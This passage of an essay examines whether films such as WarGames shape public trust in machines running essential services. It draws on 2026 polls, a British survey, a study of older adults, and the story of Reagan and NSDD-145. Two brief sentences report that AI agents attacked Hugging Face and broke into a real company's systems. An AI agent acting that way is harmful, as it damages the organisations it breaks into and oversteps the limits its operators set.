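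Real organisations can also fail this way, with each person quietly working around a problem that somebody else could have fixed. *Colossus* and *WarGames* simplify responsibility by giving each machine one brilliant designer, Forbin and Falken respectively, who can explain it to everyone else. On the afternoon of the 2003 blackout, nobody had such a complete view, because FirstEnergy's IT staff, its operators and its neighbours each knew something the others did not. Suppliers of software and equipment may also know about a weakness that their customers do not. In these stories, the supplier is usually just a name, and nobody argues over a contract, a delayed update or who should pay for repairs.

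## Does fiction shape what the public thinks of machine control?

Most people never see the inside of a control room, so films like *WarGames* may be the closest they come to watching a machine run something essential. It is hard to test whether fiction causes public distrust of such machines, partly because most polls are about AI in general, not about who or what should run the power supply.

### What people tell pollsters

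Most Americans report little trust in AI. In February 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 58% did not trust it much or at all, while 35% trusted it at least a fair amount. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that trust stayed low in March even though more people were using AI. According to Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026), Quinnipiac surveyed 1,397 adults and found that 80% were concerned about AI and 76% thought they could trust it "hardly ever" or "only some of the time".

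The last figure probably overstates distrust, because "only some of the time" is the answer a well-calibrated person would give about a system that is right only that often.

Answers also depend on what the AI is supposed to do. In a poll of 1,099 US adult citizens that ended on 2 April, YouGov (2026) found that 23% had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in AI to make ethical decisions, and 32% to make unbiased ones. Neither question measures whether people would trust a program to keep a grid's voltage steady, a task that requires little ethical judgement.

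Polls about AI running power, water or transport are much harder to find. The Center Square's *More than a third of American voters don’t trust U.S. power grid* (2026) reports a March survey of 2,659 registered voters about the grid itself, which 55% trusted and 37% did not. If that 55% and Quinnipiac's 76% applied to the same population, at least 31% of people would trust the grid but have limited trust in AI. These polls don't show whether those people would still trust the grid if an AI system began to run it.

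Quinnipiac found that people were also concerned about military uses of AI. In a British survey reported in *Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019), 34% of respondents were concerned by the prospect that AI might strengthen the country's military power by providing smarter weapons, and 17% were excited by it. But a person may still be in charge of a smarter weapon, so even this more specific question is not quite about machine control.

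### How a story might change someone's mind

Suppose someone has watched 20 films in which a computer runs something important, and 18 of them end in disaster. She knows the films are invented, but she may still come to feel that disaster is the usual result. Media researchers call this gradual effect cultivation. If it occurs, people who watch many such films should think a machine takeover is more likely than similar people who watch few.

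A single film might also be enough to shape what people think of machine control. People judge how likely an event is partly by how easily they can think of an example, and HAL killing an astronaut is easier to remember than a relay working normally all year. This effect should be strongest just after the film and fade as people forget it.

Stories also provide words and pictures for public debate. Cave and colleagues note that British tabloids often illustrate even harmless AI news with the robot from the *Terminator* films. Such pictures could change what people argue about without making anyone more worried.

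### What the surveys can show about fiction

Cave and colleagues surveyed 1,078 people from an online panel and weighted the answers to represent the UK population. Those who had heard of AI read eight statements about what it might do. They reported whether they had come across each idea in the media or in conversation, then rated from 1 to 10 how they felt about it and how likely it was. The table includes only the three most extreme ratings at the relevant end of each scale.

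| What AI might do | Had heard the idea | Thought it likely | Felt concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace people in jobs and relationships | 55% | 35% | 51% |
| Make daily life easier | 53% | 48% | 13% |
| Make computers more powerful than people | 44% | 30% | 45% |
| Provide smarter weapons | 30% | 42% | 34% |
| Become preferable to human company | 20% | 18% | 51% |
| Let people live forever | 19% | 19% | 21% |
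| Become the perfect friend | 16% | 18% | 30% |
| Make people more machine than human | 13% | 12% | 38% |

People usually thought the more familiar ideas were more likely. Across the eight statements, the correlation between the first two columns is 0.82, as one would expect if repetition makes an outcome seem probable. But familiarity was almost unrelated to concern (the correlation is 0.03). Half of the respondents worried that people might come to prefer AI to human company, although only a fifth had heard the idea before.

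The 0.82 figure is weak evidence about fiction because it is based on only eight statements and "the media" includes the news. People may also have heard more about some changes because those changes were already happening, which would make them seem likely even without films.

The survey has little direct evidence about films. When 622 people were asked how they would describe AI to a friend, 14 of them (about 2%) mentioned fiction. Fiction may still have influenced more of them, since nobody asked where their ideas came from. A quarter mentioned robots, but they could have got that idea from factories as well as films. Men were more likely than women to have heard that computers might become more powerful than people (48% against 39%). Cave and colleagues suggest that this may be because science fiction has mostly been aimed at boys and young men, but they did not ask what anyone had watched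 or read.

S. Shyam Sundar, T. Franklin Waddell and Eun Hwa Jung asked 379 Americans aged 60 to 86 to name up to three films with a robot in them, according to Penn State's *Hooray for Hollywood robots*. In results presented in 2016, those who remembered more films were less anxious about robots, even when the robots they remembered were not friendly. People also felt more positive about robots if they had sympathised with the one in the film, as many did with the robot in *Wall-E*.

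If films simply frightened people, those who remembered more portrayals should have had worse attitudes. But this too is a correlation, although Waddell wrote that remembering more portrayals "led to" better attitudes. People who like technology may watch more films about it, and people with good memories may be more confident about learning to use a robot. Every participant named at least one film, so the study also had no group that remembered none.

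These robots were possible carers, which might fetch water or remind people to take pills. Attitudes to a machine with more authority could be different. In Penn State's *Senior citizens may accept robot helpers, fear robot masters*, Sundar reports that older people were most comfortable with robots as helpers and butlers, and might fear designs with almost human autonomy. Liking *Wall-E* may therefore be a poor guide to how a person would feel about a computer running the local waterworks.

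Neither the British survey nor the film study can distinguish a brief reaction from a lasting change, because the researchers questioned people only once and did not choose what those people watched. Researchers could instead show *WarGames* to a random half of the participants and an unrelated thriller to the others, then ask both groups whether they would let a computer disconnect a faulty power line. A difference in their answers that evening would show a short-term effect. The researchers would have to ask again some months later, without reminding anyone of the film, to find out whether the effect had lasted.

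### Other reasons for distrust

People who already fear AI may be more likely to watch films about dangerous computers. Suppose that 200 people in a town of 1,000 already fear AI, and that half of them watch such films, compared with a quarter of the other 800. Of the 300 viewers, 100 (33%) fear AI, compared with 100 of the 700 non-viewers (14%). Viewers would be more than twice as likely to fear AI even if no film had changed anyone's mind. Choice could also produce the opposite pattern, and may have done so among the older Americans, if people who already liked robots had sought out films about them.

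Real events are another possible cause. The polls from February to April 2026 came before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, so that attack cannot explain their results. Repeating the same questions might show whether the attack changed people's answers, but pollsters would have to separate its effect from that of everything else that happened between the polls.

Many people also distrust whoever owns or regulates the machines. Harici's *US public trust in artificial intelligence drops as concern over job losses* reports that 31% of Americans in a 2026 Bentley University and Gallup survey did not trust businesses at all to use AI responsibly. According to FiftyPlusOne's *Americans want AI for work, but oppose data centers near home* (2026), 63% of voters told Fox News that they had little or no confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI. Yet the Annenberg Public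 Policy Center (2026) found that 65% of adult citizens thought the government had done too little to regulate it. A person can want AI to be regulated and still doubt that the present government will do it well.

The British respondents had similar doubts in 2019. About 62% disagreed that they could influence how AI develops. Some said companies would go ahead whatever the public thought, and others said politicians never listened. Films might have encouraged this attitude, but so might people's experience of companies and politicians.

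Recent changes in opinion are especially hard to attribute to fiction. Gallup (2026) found that Americans' views of AI had worsened after improving for two years, and that young adults had become noticeably more sceptical about its overall effect, its use by businesses and its effect on jobs. The best-known stories about dangerous computers are decades old, so they cannot easily explain a reversal within a year. They may still have contributed to unease that already existed.

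People also mostly cite practical concerns, such as costs and jobs, rather than rebellious computers. In the Quinnipiac poll, 65% opposed an AI data centre in their community, and their reasons included electricity costs (72%) and water use (64%). Seven in ten thought AI would cut jobs. On the present evidence, money, work and distrust of institutions explain more of the public's attitude than films do, although no study cited here measures all these causes together.

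### The president who watched *WarGames*

The best-known case of a film influencing policy on computer security involves one viewer, President Reagan. MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity* includes the journalist Fred Kaplan's account, from his book *Dark Territory*. A few days after seeing *WarGames*, Reagan described its plot at a White House meeting and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like it could really happen. Vessey returned a week later and said, "Mr. President, the problem is much worse than you think." Kaplan writes that the question set off memos, studies and meetings that led to a directive on computer security, NSDD-145, in September 1984.

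The White House log *The Daily Diary of President Ronald Reagan* (1983) records that Reagan and his wife watched the film at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after its release. It also lists meetings with members of Congress about arms control on 7 and 8 June, so he had a chance to mention the film.

The question to Vessey has weaker support. Kaplan dates it to 8 June. Reagan's *Diary Entry* for that day (1983) describes a meeting with congressional leaders and mentions that the Joint Chiefs attended his announcement in the Rose Garden, but it doesn't mention the film or any question about it. The entry is short, so this omission proves little, although Reagan did sometimes record how a film had affected him. In October, he wrote that *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear war, had left him "greatly depressed".

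Mark Weinberg, a press aide who watched *WarGames* with the Reagans, confirms that the president later mentioned it to members of Congress. But he remembers Nancy Reagan asking at the screening whether it could really happen. Both Reagans may have asked, or one story may derive from the other. According to a forum post by mahatmakanejeeves (2023), *On June 3, 1983, "WarGames" premiered*, a 1991 biography by Lou Cannon described Reagan retelling the plot, and Kaplan added the question to Vessey in 2016. If that is correct, the question, which is the most important part of the story, appeared in print 33 years after the event.

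It is harder still to judge how much the film contributed to the directive. An early draft, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), survives with a CIA routing note dated 7 September 1983. The note, which does not mention the film, says that a member of the National Security Council staff had set up a small group to rewrite a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications, and that the group first met on 29 August. It adds that the draft now also covered computers, which significantly changed its scope.

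The date fits Kaplan's account, since the group met less than 12 weeks after the question he describes. The addition of computers fits too, but officials had another reason for it. The final text, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), begins with the point that advances in microelectronics were erasing the distinction between telecommunications and computing. The concern also predated the film. *In 1976, NSA Was Tasked to Help Secure Private Communications* (Aftergood, 2012) describes an order from President Ford's time that responded to Soviet interception of private American communications. The government would probably have updated its policy without *WarGames*, though perhaps later or with less attention from top officials.

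In The Washington Times (2018), Weinberg called *WarGames* the only film he knew to have affected Reagan's thinking as president, but added that it had reinforced his views and not changed them. This can seem to contradict his comment to MEL Magazine that it was "just not true" that films had influenced Reagan's policies on the Soviet Union and nuclear weapons. Both statements concern nuclear war, on which Reagan had held firm opinions for years. A film could more easily have influenced him on computer security, where he may have had no firm opinions.

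Congressional committees also watched clips from *WarGames* while they considered the first federal laws against hacking, according to Kevin Bankston, a technology and privacy lawyer who spoke to MEL Magazine. Those laws preceded the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. In New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration*, Bankston ranks the film among the best examples of science fiction directly influencing policy.

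None of this required a change in public opinion. The president loved the cinema, and the film reached him through a screenwriter, Lawrence Lasker, whose parents had been his friends. Lasker had taken advice from Willis Ware, a RAND computer scientist who, according to Bankston, had warned the Defense Department about intruders for years without success. If Kaplan is right, an expert's warning reached the department through the film and then the president. A film with the same plot but without these connections might have sold as many tickets and had no effect on policy.

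### Useful warnings or the wrong risks?

People who value such films can point to Ware. David Kirby, who studies scientists' work in film, calls this kind of influence "the WarGames effect". He told MEL Magazine that many scientists advise on films because they hope to frighten the public into supporting a cause. Advisers on *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, for instance, wanted people to take seriously the idea of an asteroid hitting the Earth, and public hearings followed. Kirby thinks these films work because they show a frightening future that people can still prevent.

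Critics worry more about which dangers the stories emphasize. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* examines the limitations of the most common fictional and factual stories about AI. Cave and colleagues fear that people who picture AI as a robot will worry about armed machines and overlook biased algorithms. They add that exaggerated fears could keep useful systems out of service and that exaggerated hopes could lead people to trust bad ones. Even Bankston, who admires *WarGames*, says it helped create the stereotype of the hacker as a lone young man who breaks into things.

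Even a good warning may leave people unsure how to respond. Lasker recalled that a general in charge of the air defence command loved the film's message that humans should stay involved in decisions about nuclear weapons. The 1984 directive dealt instead with spies and intruders. Weinberg connects the film with Reagan's support for a missile shield as protection against an accidental launch. Viewers could therefore use the same film to argue for better computer security, human control of missiles or a very expensive defence system.

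For essential services, the films seem most useful when they prompt a question that an engineer can answer, such as "Could a stranger get into this system by telephone?" Grid companies now have to ask a similar question about inverters. "Will the machine turn against us?" is much harder to answer, though it is less fanciful than it was in 2019, now that AI agents have broken into a real company's systems. Neither question would lead anyone to check whether technicians had tested a track circuit.

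The critics' argument depends on frightening stories crowding out such ordinary concerns. That may happen in a newspaper, where a picture of a killer robot takes the place of another picture. There is less sign of it among the Americans Quinnipiac polled, who were still worried about jobs, water and their electricity bills.
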